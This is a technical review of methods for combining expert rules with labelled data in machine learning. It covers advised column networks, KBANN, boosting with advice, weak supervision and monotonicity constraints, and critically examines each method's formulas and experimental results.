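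The conflict might not matter much for weights between 0 and 1, because multiplying a whole loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. But the main experiments used α = 1, which multiplies the loss by zero. A network trained that way would learn nothing from its labels, and this one clearly did learn, so the program must have differed from the written algorithm. It may have reduced the weight of the labels only for records that a rule covers, which would fit the justification for α = 1 that the advice affects only some records and links. If so, the labels of covered records had no influence, and the main experiments did not balance data against advice on those records.

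The gates might also explain the faster training, regardless of the rules' content. A gate above 1 increases a record's effect on each weight update, much as a higher learning rate would. One could test this by applying the same gates to randomly chosen records. If training still sped up, the cause would be the gates rather than the expert's knowledge. Das and colleagues did not run this control.

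### Results on four data sets

Das and colleagues compared the advised network with an identical column network without advice. Both had ten layers with 40 units each. They held out 40% of the records for testing and trained on 3% to 48% of the total, using 24% when they compared training speed. They averaged every result over five runs.

| Task | Records and links | Training on 24% of the data | Training on 3% to 48% of the data |
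|---|---|---|---|
| Type of diabetes in PubMed abstracts | 19,717 abstracts, 44,338 citations | Same final score, reached sooner | Advised network ahead at every size |
| Relevance of tweets to disasters | 8,000 tweets, 35,000 links by author or place | Same final score, reached sooner | Advised network ahead at every size |
| Purpose of corporate messages | 3,119 messages, about 1,000,000 links by source | Higher final score, reached sooner | Micro-F1 ahead on small samples; macro-F1 nearly equal |
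| Stance in online debates | 6,662 posts, about 25,000 links by author or thread | Higher final score, reached sooner | Advised network ahead on both measures |

The smallest samples differ a good deal in absolute terms. Three per cent is about 590 PubMed abstracts but only 94 corporate messages.

Two findings for PubMed and the tweets are hard to reconcile. Both networks reached the same final score with 24% of the data, yet the advised network was supposedly ahead at every sample size, including sizes close to 24%. The lead there may have been too small to notice in one set of curves. Alternatively, the networks in the sample-size runs may not have finished training. Those runs would then partly measure training speed again and overstate the saving in labels.

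On the corporate messages, the advice improved micro-F1 but barely improved macro-F1, except with very small samples. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Das and colleagues suggest that the rules did not apply to some of the classes. The improvement in micro-F1 would then come mainly from the classes that the rules did cover.

The results appear as curves, without tables of scores, so they don't give a number of labels saved. Das and colleagues call the performance on small samples "statistically superior" but name no statistical test.

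The peer-reviewed 2021 conference version adds an experiment on the number of rules. The main results for the debates used six. Adding more helped a little with small samples, but Das and colleagues report that the difference was not significant and suggest that the first six were already the most important. If so, an expert can stop after a few rules, and this kind of advice takes little effort. But Das and colleagues chose the order of the rules themselves, and an expert who does not know which rules matter most may need to write more.

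### Deliberately wrong rules

Das and colleagues tested bad advice by changing the preferred labels in the debate rules to wrong ones. They trained the network with α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The wrong rules did little damage at 0.2 and 0.4 but made the predictions worse at higher values. The researchers say the network performs well with bad advice as long as α is at most 0.5, which agrees with the threshold in the combined gradient. They report similar behaviour on the other three data sets but show results only for the debates.

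With α at 0.2 or 0.4, the network with wrong rules sometimes did better than the network without advice. This might be chance, since each result averages only five runs, or the gates might help training regardless of the rules' content.

The test doesn't show whether any weight is both safe and useful. The wrong rules were safe at weights of 0.2 and 0.4, but the good rules produced their gains at a weight of 1, and neither version of the study reports how much good rules help at the safe weights. Someone who doesn't know whether the rules are right still has to choose α. Keeping the value that best predicts held-out labels fails if those labels share the training labels' systematic errors, just as the clinic's skewed records favoured the wrong doctor.

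Reversing every rule is also an unusual mistake. An expert is more likely to write a rule that holds for most cases and fails for a recognisable minority. An average over all test records can hide the damage to that minority.

### Missing comparisons

The network's main claimed advantage is resistance to systematic noise, but the experiments provide evidence about scarce labels, not systematically wrong ones. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold-standard labels, so the test labels could contain the same errors as the training labels. A network that correctly overruled a biased labeller would then score lower. They could have inserted a known pattern of errors into the training labels and left the test labels unchanged, but they inserted errors only into the advice.

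The only baseline was the same network without advice. Das and colleagues mention several methods that make neural networks robust to wrong labels, but they excluded them as addressing a different problem, mainly because such methods try to model the noise, which they consider impossible when the noise is systematic. A comparison would have shown whether those methods do fail in this setting. Researchers have since developed many methods for handling wrong labels in linked records. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) uses the labels of neighbouring records, and *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) is designed to find and correct wrong labels. Neither needs a human adviser, so advice would now have to outperform them to justify the expert's time.

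Another useful baseline would be the rules without any network. *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) includes this baseline when it compares hand-written rules with graph neural networks, the broader family of networks that, like column networks, pass information along links. The rules scored 0.698 at identifying fraudulent entities in simulated payroll data, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Combining them with a graph network raised the score to 0.801. No graph network alone matched the rules at identifying fraudulent links. The simulation favoured the rules because they were designed with knowledge of how the fraud was generated, but the baseline still shows how much the network contributes.

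Das and colleagues' rules cover only some records, so they could not classify a whole data set alone. Neither version of the study reports how many records the rules covered or how often they were right. The algorithm's masks also include every matching record in the network, even the held-out ones. If the gates stayed on during testing, the rules could have changed the test predictions directly, and some of the apparent improvement would not be due to learning.

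Experts did not write the rules, although the system was intended for them. No physician wrote the four PubMed rules, and Das and colleagues suggest that physicians could do better. According to the 2021 version, the rules for the other data sets came from "simple inspection" and an understanding of the subject. Das and colleagues also argue in that version that advice is independent of noisy labels because experts typically give it before they see the data. Rules written after inspecting a data set may lack that independence. Under one rule, a tweet is probably not about a disaster if its author usually posts about other things. To apply this rule, the program needs to know what the author's other tweets are about, so errors in their labels could carry over into the advice.

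### Rules with learned weights

An expert's rules are rarely equally reliable, but α gives them all the same weight. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) describes KENN, a system that learns a separate weight for each rule during training. The rules form an extra layer at the end of the network. *Knowledge Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (Werner, Layaïda and colleagues, 2023) puts the same layer on top of graph neural networks and tests it on four data sets, including PubMed.

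One of their rules is that if paper x is about AI and cites paper y, then y is about AI too. Logically, this means that at least one of three statements is true: x is not about AI, x does not cite y, or y is about AI. The layer raises the scores of these statements by a total of w, the weight of the rule, and gives most of the increase to the statement that already has the highest score:

increase for statement i = w × e^(score of i) / sum of e^score over all the statements

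Suppose the network is 95% sure that x is about AI and undecided about y, and the citation is certain. With w = 1, the rule raises the probability that y is about AI from 50% to about 72%. It lowers the probability for x by only about 0.2 percentage points. If cited papers in the labelled data are often about something else, training can reduce w towards zero, so that the rule has almost no effect.

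Learning the weights removes the need to guess how reliable each rule is, and suits experts who are right about some things and wrong about others. But training learns the weights from the labels, so if the labels are systematically wrong and a rule correctly contradicts them, training will reduce that rule's weight. A fixed α above 0.5 could overrule such labels, which makes fixed weights better suited to doubtful labels, provided someone has good reason to trust the rules.

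The extra layer also changes every prediction made after training, whereas a penalty applies only during training. *Logic-Guided Graph Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) uses logical rules to steer a graph generator while it produces each graph. The study also tests rules that the training data did not follow. Such methods can make outputs follow a rule, but that doesn't show that the model has learned more from its examples.

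### Rules that a network has already learned

A correct rule can still be useless if the network would have learned the same thing from the data. Sarkar and Paul (2026), in *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned*, worked out how to measure this. Their "rules" are statistics that an expert considers relevant, such as the number of rings in a molecule, and they enter the network through an extra branch. The rules name no preferred label, so this is a different kind of advice from that of Das and colleagues, but the measure applies to any information that someone adds to a trained network:

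value of a rule = I(Y; S | T)

Y is the correct answer, S is the rule's output and T is the network's internal representation of the case. The conditional mutual information between Y and S given T is how much S reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y once T is known. If T determines S, this value is zero, however true or sophisticated the rule is.

Sarkar and Paul added ten kinds of statistics, one at a time, to two graph networks that predicted a chemical property of molecules. Adding ring counts cut the average error by 27% in one network and 32% in the other. The property includes a penalty for rings of more than six atoms, which the networks had trouble learning from the links between atoms. None of the other nine statistics produced a clear improvement, and two made the stronger network slightly worse. A statistic that a network fails to learn isn't always useful, since triangle counts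 were the least learned statistic in one of the networks and adding them made no difference.

They also ran a kind of control that the column network experiments lack. On a data set about molecules that inhibit HIV, the statistics that their method selected improved the score by 0.021, and a random selection of the same size improved it by 0.015, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right statistics. But on the chemical property, a random selection gave only about a seventh of the improvement. When they shuffled the rules' outputs among the cases, the predictions never clearly improved, and on three social network data sets the predictions became clearly worse. This result does not carry over to Das and colleagues' gates, which change the size of the updates as well as the information available.

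Another of their experiments concerns rules of the form "linked records tend to have the same label". They compared graph networks with and without a layer that spreads probable labels along the links, on eleven data sets including PubMed. The networks had already learned a median of 99% of what the layer could contribute. Many of the rules in this section, including those about AI papers and tweet authors, use the same tendency. A column network averages over neighbours at every layer, so it is likely to learn much of what such rules express once it has enough labels.

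With few labels, a network may not learn the pattern that a rule describes, so adding the rule can help more. Sarkar and Paul selected their statistics by training networks on half of the data and looking for what those networks had missed. On a data set of online discussions, one statistic stood out clearly in this test, but adding it to a network trained on all the data brought no improvement.

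## Guidance prepared before training compared with advice used during it

The column network of Das and colleagues uses the expert's rules again after every pass over the data. Rules can also be used only before training, either to set a network's starting weights or to label examples automatically. This is simpler, but training can then override the rules if the data contradicts them.

### Rules as starting weights

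*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a program that translates rules into a neural network. One of its tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. Fourteen rules from the biological literature describe promoters in steps. Certain DNA letters at certain positions imply "contact", others imply "conformation", and contact and conformation together imply a promoter. KBANN gives each basic fact an input unit, each intermediate conclusion such as "contact" a hidden unit, and the final conclusion an output unit.

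Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − threshold))

To encode the rule "IF B, C and D hold and E does not, THEN A", KBANN gives the connections from B, C and D a weight of 4 and the connection from E a weight of −4, and sets the threshold at 10. When all the conditions are met, the total is 12 and the activation of A is 0.88. When one of them fails, the total is 8 and the activation is 0.12. The network therefore gives the same answers as the rules before training begins. KBANN also adds inputs that the rules don't mention and connections with weights near zero, so that the network can learn what the expert left out.

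On their own, the promoter rules recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 DNA sequences in the data. A second set of rules, for finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it removes, classified 61% of cases correctly but found only 3% of one kind of boundary. But after training, the KBANN networks classified new cases better than six methods that learned from examples alone and two others that combined rules with examples. Towell and Shavlik say this is because the rules identified both the relevant inputs and useful intermediate conclusions. The networks' advantage over an ordinary network shrank as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if the rules were making up for missing labels.

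Starting weights set from rules give no lasting protection against wrong labels, because the loss doesn't include those weights. Suppose a correct rule gives a case a probability of 0.88 and the label is wrongly 0. The gradient is the label minus the probability, or −0.88, and each pass lowers the probability further until it approaches zero. The advice weight α is effectively zero from the first update, so the network ends up agreeing with a correct rule only if fewer than half of the cases the rule covers are mislabelled.

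Starting weights are an inductive bias because training tends to settle on a solution near them. This makes them useful when labels are scarce, but weak when labels are systematically wrong.

Towell and Shavlik did experiment with a way to hold on to the rules. It adds a penalty to the loss for every weight w that moves away from its starting value w₀:

penalty = λ × sum of (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

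This penalty pulls the weights back towards the rules at every training step. Each weight can add at most λ to the penalty, however far it moves, so the pull is strongest for small departures and fades for large ones. Enough contrary data can still override a rule. Towell and Shavlik valued the penalty mainly because it kept the trained network easy to interpret. They left it out of the experiments they reported, so those experiments didn't test whether it would protect correct rules from wrong labels.

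### The same advice at the start or in every gradient

Odom, Khot and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning* (2015), made the direct comparison. Their learner gives each case a score, which it converts into a probability P, and improves the score by adding small decision trees one after another. To build the next tree, it calculates a gradient for every training example, which is normally the label minus P, and fits the tree to these gradients. Odom and colleagues added an expert's preference rules to the gradient:

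gradient = (1 − α) × (label − P) + α × (rules in favour − rules against)

Here α is the advice weight, as in the paper's algorithm. (The paper's derivation uses the same letter for the weight on the data.)

In the combined gradient of Das and colleagues, the push from a rule fades as the model comes to agree with it. Here the advice part doesn't contain P, so a rule always pushes equally hard. Suppose the label is wrongly 0 and one rule correctly prefers 1. The gradient is then

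−(1 − α)P + α

and P settles at α/(1 − α). This is above one half once α exceeds 1/3, so one rule outvotes a wrong label at a lower weight than the 1/2 that the other formula requires. Two rules that agree outvote it once α exceeds 1/5. If α is 1/2 or more, the gradient never becomes negative, and each new tree pushes P higher.

The threshold is the same for a wrong rule and a correct label, so when α is above 1/3, a single wrong rule overrides perfect labels. Below 1/3, the outcome depends on how many labels are wrong, because a tree averages over the cases it can't tell apart. With α = 0.25, a correct rule overrides the labels if fewer than 83% of those in such a group are wrong, and a wrong rule does no lasting harm if fewer than 17% are. Odom and colleagues found that good advice helped for α from 0.25 to 0.75, but they did not test bad advice, which would always override the labels at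 the upper end of that range.

They compared three learners. The first had no advice, the second used the advice as its first tree and built the remaining trees from the labels alone, and the third used the advice in every gradient.

| Task | No advice | Advice as first tree | Advice in every gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 52.5% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Image labelling, each region on its own | 68.6% | 68.8% | 97.0% |
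| Image labelling, with neighbouring regions | 69.3% | 91.6% | 99.1% |

In the driving task, the learner imitated a driver on a five-lane motorway. The 10,000 training examples came from a driver who sometimes chose badly, for instance by always keeping to the left lane. The 10,000 test examples came from a driver who drove correctly. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless there was a car ahead, and it applied to 55% of the training examples. When the advice was used as the first tree, the learner did no better than with no advice, evidently because the later trees still learned the bad driver's habits.

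The image task was to label regions in microscope images of a fruit fly's nerve cord as membrane, mitochondria, cell interior or cell exterior. Odom and colleagues deliberately mislabelled membrane regions to imitate human labelling errors. The advice applied to 27% of the training examples. When the learner could also use information about neighbouring regions, advice in the first tree raised accuracy by 22 points, about three quarters of the gain from using it in every gradient. This suggests that later training doesn't always undo advice given at the start. But the models in this task had only five trees, and with more trees the labels might have further weakened the effect of the advice.

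### Planted errors and a misleading average

The image experiment was close to a best case for advice. Odom and colleagues planted the wrong labels and then gave advice about the part of the data that contained them, to mimic an expert who knows where labelling goes wrong. Real experts may know their subject well without knowing which labels to distrust. The result still shows that a correct rule can repair a systematic error if it is applied throughout training, which the column network experiments did not test.

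The comparison also changes both the timing and the amount of advice, because the third learner received advice in every gradient, once per tree, rather than only in the first tree. A stronger first tree might have had a longer-lasting effect, but Odom and colleagues don't report trying one.

Even the timing is less important than it looks, because advice in the gradient again amounts to a change of labels. The gradient is the same as 1 − α times an ordinary gradient with an altered label:

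altered label = label + α/(1 − α) × (rules in favour − rules against)

With α = 0.25, one rule in favour turns a wrong label of 0 into 1/3 and a correct label of 1 into 4/3. A program could alter all the labels before training, discard the rules and get exactly the same gradients, so advice that never changes can be added to the objective before training just as well as during it. The second learner therefore differs from the third in whether the advice is part of the objective or only part of the starting point.

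This further weakens Das and colleagues' untested claim that their framework is more general than pre-processing. Their program turns the rules into masks before training.

A further task shows why overall accuracy can mislead. Odom and colleagues wanted a model that recognises mitochondria, but the training labels recorded only whether a region was inside or outside a cell. The advice had to supply the difference. These are the results for learners that used neighbouring regions:

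| | No advice | Advice as first tree | Advice in every gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mitochondria | 79.7% | 86.3% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy on everything else | 91.7% | 90.3% | 99.5% |
| Overall | 91.6% | 90.3% | 99.4% |

Using advice in every gradient gave the best overall result but the worst result on mitochondria, the one class the model was supposed to find. The figures imply that mitochondria made up less than 1% of the regions, so a model that never found any would have scored about 99%. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018), a later journal version, gives an example of the advice used in this task: a region with many neighbours is probably membrane. Such a rule helps the model reject regions but not recognise mitochondria, which likely explains the poor result on that class.

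The better learner depends on how serious a miss is. If 50 regions in 10,000 are mitochondria, the learner with advice in its first tree would find about 43 of them and raise about 965 false alarms, while the learner with advice in every gradient would find about 38 and raise 50 false alarms. The choice also depends on the features. Without information about neighbouring regions, both ways of using the advice improved accuracy on mitochondria from 73.0% to about 84%.

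Odom and colleagues also tested random noise, in a task about who had worked under whom in the film industry, but without the learner that had advice in its first tree. Advice in every gradient raised accuracy from 55.5% to 84.5% with 5% noise, and from 57.6% to 75.9% with 25% noise. The gain from advice shrank as the noise increased, and the learner without advice did no worse. If the advice had worked mainly by correcting the noise, the gain should have grown. The advice seems to have supplied knowledge that the learner could not get from the data even when most labels were right.

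The journal version repeats these results and adds a small test with scarce labels. On invented data about heart attacks, with 50 training examples, accuracy was 64.0% without advice, 74.9% with a rule that high cholesterol means a heart attack is likely, and 82.0% with advice that the risk keeps rising as cholesterol rises. Odom and Natarajan still list the effect of wrong advice as a question for future work. They state that the expert gives all the advice before learning starts, so these experiments compare two uses of prewritten rules and don't test live advice.

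### Rules that label the data

Fixed advice can enter the objective through altered labels, so an expert could instead use rules to produce the labels from the start. This is called weak supervision, and people use it when they have plenty of examples but few labels. The expert writes labelling functions, each of which votes for a label or abstains. In a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, one function votes for the class "cofactor" if the text contains that word. Small mistakes matter because the program applies each function to the whole data set. For example, another function in the same task looked for "not" and matched "notable".

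The functions often disagree, so a "label model" combines their votes. The simplest one takes a majority vote, while others give more weight to more accurate functions. Suppose three functions with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 vote yes, yes and no on an example. If both answers are equally common and the functions make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

odds of yes = (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 6.2

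This is a probability of 0.86. If only the first function votes "yes", the odds are 4 × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6), or about 1.14, and the probability is 0.53. A majority vote would then choose "no", but the weighted vote narrowly chooses "yes", as the best function did.

A label model can estimate the accuracies without any true labels, by looking at how often the functions agree. Count a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and let a be twice a function's accuracy minus one, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three functions above. If their mistakes are independent, the average product of two functions' votes equals the product of their values of a. Write c₁₂ for the average product of the first two functions' votes, and so on. Then

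a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

so a₁ is 0.6, which means an accuracy of 0.8. The label model has recovered the right figure from the votes alone.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the second function is an exact copy of the first, the two always agree, so c₁₂ is 1 while c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.12, and the formula gives a₁ = 1. The label model's estimate is then that both functions are always right, although they are wrong 20% of the time. Rules based on the same misconception look accurate because they agree with each other, just as an adviser whose errors match those in the data looks accurate because the two agree.

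In the final step, an ordinary model trains on the combined labels, and it can improve on the functions. A review that contains "delicious" often contains other words of praise, so the model can learn to recognise good reviews on which every function abstains. But it can also learn the functions' systematic mistakes.

### Rules against a few clean labels

Methods for training on such labels have become elaborate, and most use some correctly labelled examples, known as a validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared five weak supervision methods with simply training on the validation set. They used eight English data sets, including news topics, film reviews and the recognition of names in text. Every method started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning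 RoBERTa on the validation set alone beat every weak supervision method in almost every case.

The validation sets had up to 12,000 examples, so the researchers also tried smaller ones. With fewer than five clean labels per class, a leading weak supervision method did better than fine-tuning. With ten per class, fine-tuning had caught up on most of the classification tasks. On the hardest name-recognition task, it needed 400 labelled sentences to catch up, only 0.3% of the number the functions had labelled.

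Weak supervision also failed without any clean labels. Zhu and colleagues chose settings by how well a model predicted the labels produced by the labelling functions. The trained models barely outperformed those functions. They did no better than models with randomly chosen settings, presumably because the validation labels contained the same errors as the training labels.

RoBERTa's earlier training was an important reason it resisted the functions' mistakes. Early in fine-tuning, the model predicted the true labels better than the functions' labels, though it had seen only the latter. With further training, it began to reproduce the functions' errors. Similar models that had learned from much less text fitted the errors sooner and struggled to outperform the functions. So weak supervision worked partly because of a bias that the language model already had. Using that bias depends on stopping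 training at the right moment, and clean labels are needed to find that moment.

### Why a second benchmark gave a different answer

Two years later, Zhang, Cai and colleagues argued in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) that these results reflected easy tasks and poor labelling functions. They first repeated some of the earlier experiments and got similar results. The table gives three of these repeats. "Functions" means the clean labels served only for validation, and "functions, then labels" means training then continued on the clean labels.

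| Task | Clean labels per class | Clean labels alone | Functions | Functions, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 5 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| Type of question | 50 | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 76.7% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 50 | 94.7% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| Chemicals and proteins | 5 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| Chemicals and proteins | 50 | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

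With five labels per class, rules and labels together did much better than either alone. With 50, the rules made little difference on two of the three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on them alone catches up with the better of the two methods that use functions. On four of six older tasks, the crossover came below 200 labels. They then chose new tasks with more classes, rarer classes or a need for expert knowledge, and took more care over the functions. On two of these, the crossover came after 1,000 labels. On a third, about unfair terms in online contracts, training on clean labels alone had not caught up even with all 200 available labels.

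| Task | Clean labels | Labels alone | Functions, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' queries, 77 classes | about 60 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Amazon reviews, 31 classes | about 360 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| | 5,805 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes (macro-F1) | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues counted labels per class while Zhang and colleagues counted them in total. A thousand labels for 77 kinds of bank query is about 13 per class, close to the ten at which Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning caught up. In the contracts, more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 labels include fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes, or about two each. With that few labels, Zhu and colleagues also found that functions helped.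 Zhang and colleagues make a good case that real tasks often have many classes or rare ones, which makes even ten labels per class hard to collect.

The benefit can also be small even when the crossover comes late. On the Amazon reviews, labelling functions added 2.5 percentage points with 360 labels but less than one point with about 1,450. Few people would write them for a gain of half a point, even one that persists as labels are added.

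The comparison also leaves out about 250 correctly labelled examples that people studied to write functions for the bank queries. With 250 further labels, the model with functions reached 75.2%, the same as a model trained on 500 labels without functions. This second comparison may understate the benefit of the functions, because their users could have trained on the first 250 labels too. But it suggests that part of the apparent reduction in labels comes from leaving out those the rule writers had already used.

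The contract terms provide better evidence. A law graduate student wrote the functions for them after studying only 24 labelled examples. With 100 clean labels, the model with these functions had a macro-F1 of 0.483, while a model without them reached 0.347 with 200. The functions here contained knowledge that would have taken many labels to convey.

Better rules can also raise the crossover. For the task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the existing functions after consulting a doctoral student in neuroscience. The share of correct votes rose from 55% to 63%, while the share of examples with a vote fell from 86% to 81%. Measured by F1, the crossover rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600. The size of this improvement is uncertain because two tables in the study give different accuracies, 81.6% and 61.3%, for the model trained on all 1,607 labels without functions.

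Weighting votes by estimated accuracy contributed little. Across the tasks for which Zhang and colleagues report a full comparison, a simple majority vote did about as well as the best label model that estimates accuracies, and better than some. With 200 labels, one such model raised the score on the contract terms only from 0.347 to 0.352, while a majority vote raised it to 0.582.

Unlike clean labels, functions can be adapted to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took functions written for English requests to a voice assistant and applied them, without writing new rules, to machine translations of Chinese and Japanese requests. The crossover in both languages came after more than 1,000 labels. In Norwegian, where the researchers pretended to have only a fifth of the data and filled the gap with translated English requests, it came after 1,500.

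### Crude rules about what people prefer

The benefit also depends on how many labels are already available when developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, wrote functions that picked the longer answer, the one with more numbers, or the one with fewer offensive words. On a large set of human choices about helpful and harmless answers, the combined functions' picks matched people's choices only 53% of the time. Adding pairs labelled by the functions brought no improvement when the training data already included 7,236 or 14,472 human choices. With 1,448, the best result was a rise in F1 from 53.1% to 54.1%.

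On a smaller data set, the combined functions agreed with people 68% of the time. The researchers generated new pairs of answers for this data set, labelled them with the functions, and raised F1 from 71.2% to 78.2%. The 78.2% is probably too high, because it is the best result from many amounts of added data and the test set had only 386 pairs.

In an example from Hauptvogel and colleagues, such functions were given two chatbot answers to the question of when Nebraska joined the union, and chose "What year?" over the correct "1867". The functions measure surface features of an answer, so a model that learns from them can become better at predicting typical choices without learning anything about whether an answer is true.

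### Using rules and labels together

A learner with both rules and clean labels can use the rules first and the labels afterwards, or combine the two throughout training. Zhu and colleagues tested both approaches. In the first, the model trains on labels produced by the rules and then continues on the clean labels alone. L2R, a method of the second kind, weights each rule-labelled example so that the resulting model does as well as possible on the clean ones.

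The simple approach was to train a model in the ordinary way on the functions' labels, and then on the clean ones. It matched or beat L2R and the other sophisticated method on every task when all of them included the second phase, and it needed far less computing. Zhu and colleagues report that other ways they tried of combining the two kinds of label did considerably worse. With 50 clean labels per class, however, even the two-phase approach was less than 1% better than training on clean labels alone on six of the eight data sets.

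In the two-phase approach, as in KBANN, the rules set the starting point, and training on the labels can then override them. Overriding them is useful here. When Zhu and colleagues varied which clean examples they used in the second phase, the results were best when the clean label contradicted the functions' label in about half of them, and much worse when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the functions.

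In the driving experiment of Odom and colleagues, the same order, with rules first and labels afterwards, made the advice worthless because the rule was right and the labels were wrong. This order works well when the labels are more trustworthy than the rules, but rules that are more trustworthy than the labels have to stay in the training objective. None of these studies tested the same rules in all three ways, as starting weights, as automatic labels and as part of every gradient, while varying whether the rules or the labels were wrong.

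## Constraints on what the model may learn

The rules in the last two sections give the correct label for certain cases. An expert who doesn't know the label may still know how the answers relate to one another, for instance that the risk of heart disease does not fall as blood pressure rises. This monotonicity constraint excludes every model that predicts otherwise, though it doesn't provide a label for any patient.

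### How a monotonicity constraint corrects noisy rates

Suppose a clinic sorts patients into four equal groups by blood pressure, and the shares with heart disease are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The third rate breaks the constraint. The closest rates that satisfy it, by squared error with equal weights, replace the two middle values with their average:

0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. If the constraint is true, the averaging removes noise. If the true rates in the middle groups are 0.2 and 0.4, the observed rates come out in the wrong order about 10% of the time with ten patients in each group, and less than 0.1% of the time with 100. The constraint changes nothing when the observed rates are already in the right order, so with more data it rarely affects the results.

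The benefit of a monotonicity constraint lasts longer where the true curve is flat or the groups are closely spaced, because noise can still reverse the order of neighbouring values. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) considers a curve measured once at each of n points. The error of isotonic regression falls in proportion to (log n)/n if the true curve is flat, and to n^(−2/3) if it rises steadily. The raw measurements don't become more accurate as n grows.

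If the constraint is false and the true rates in the middle groups are 0.4 and 0.2, averaging biases both estimates by 0.1, however many patients the clinic sees. Averaging also halves the variance, so it still helps with fewer than ten patients per group but does harm with more. The doctor's guess at a coefficient has the same kind of crossover. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) reports that isotonic regression tolerates small departures from monotonicity but does worse than the raw data when the departure is large enough.

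### Monotonic statements in decision trees

Kokel, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting*, added such statements to gradient boosting, which, like the learner of Odom and colleagues, adds small decision trees one after another. When a tree splits on a constrained input, cases with low values go left and cases with high values go right. If the output should rise with the input, the violation at that split is

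ζ = average prediction on the left − average prediction on the right − ε

where ε is a tolerance. The training objective is

sum of squared errors + (λ/2) × sum of ζ² over the splits where ζ is positive

and λ sets the strength of the advice. The program first grows each tree from the data alone. It then lowers the predictions on the left of a violating split by (λ/2)ζ divided by the number of examples there, and raises those on the right in the same way.

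Suppose the two branches predict 0.4 and 0.2, with ten examples in each, and λ = 5 and ε = 0. The correction is 0.05, which gives 0.35 and 0.25. With 100 examples in each branch, the correction is 0.005, so enough data can outweigh a false statement. With two examples in each branch, the formula overshoots and gives 0.15 and 0.45. The correction depends on how each new tree splits the data, so altering the labels before training can't replace it, as it could for the preference rules of Odom and colleagues.

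Kokel and colleagues compared this method with ordinary boosting on 15 standard data sets and two less familiar ones. Every model had 30 trees. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy for yes-or-no questions and mean squared error for quantities.

| Task | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Heart disease | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| Return of breast cancer | 62.1% | 69.6% |
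| Repayment of home loans | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Fuel economy of cars (error) | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| House prices in Boston (error) | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Price of shipping by truck (error) | 1.90 | 1.85 |

The advice significantly improved the results on 10 of the 15 standard data sets. The two largest gains in accuracy were on medical data sets with about 300 patients each, while the gain on the much larger income data was tiny. But about 70% of the patients in the breast cancer data had no recurrence, so always predicting "no recurrence" would have done about as well as the advised model. Kokel and colleagues conclude that the method is never worse than learning from data alone, although in their results the advice raised the error on the Boston house prices by 12%.

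Only the home loans experiment varied the amount of training data. The advised model outperformed the unadvised one at every sample size, including the full data set. Each model had only 30 trees, so some of the gap on the full data set might reflect faster training rather than better use of the data.

### Regions that belong to a class

An expert can also say that every case in some region belongs to one class. *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) used two such rules from doctors. One was that breast cancer will return if it has spread to at least five lymph nodes and the tumour measures at least 4 cm.

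A linear support vector machine gives each case a weighted score, here w₁L + w₂T, and compares it with a threshold γ. It tries to place each labelled case at least 1 beyond the threshold, on the correct side. The doctors' rule makes the same demand of every point in the region, and there are infinitely many. But if neither weight is negative, the lowest score in the region is at its corner, where L = 5 and T = 4. Three linear conditions therefore cover the whole region:

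w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 and 5w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ γ + 1

Fung and colleagues prove that a similar translation works for any region with flat sides. Because experts can be wrong, they allow some slack on each condition and minimise

ν × slack on the labels + μ × slack on the rules + size of the weights

If μ is small compared with ν, the labels can override a rule. If ν is zero, the classifier learns from the rules alone. *Knowledge-Based Nonlinear Kernel Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2003) extended the method to curved boundaries.

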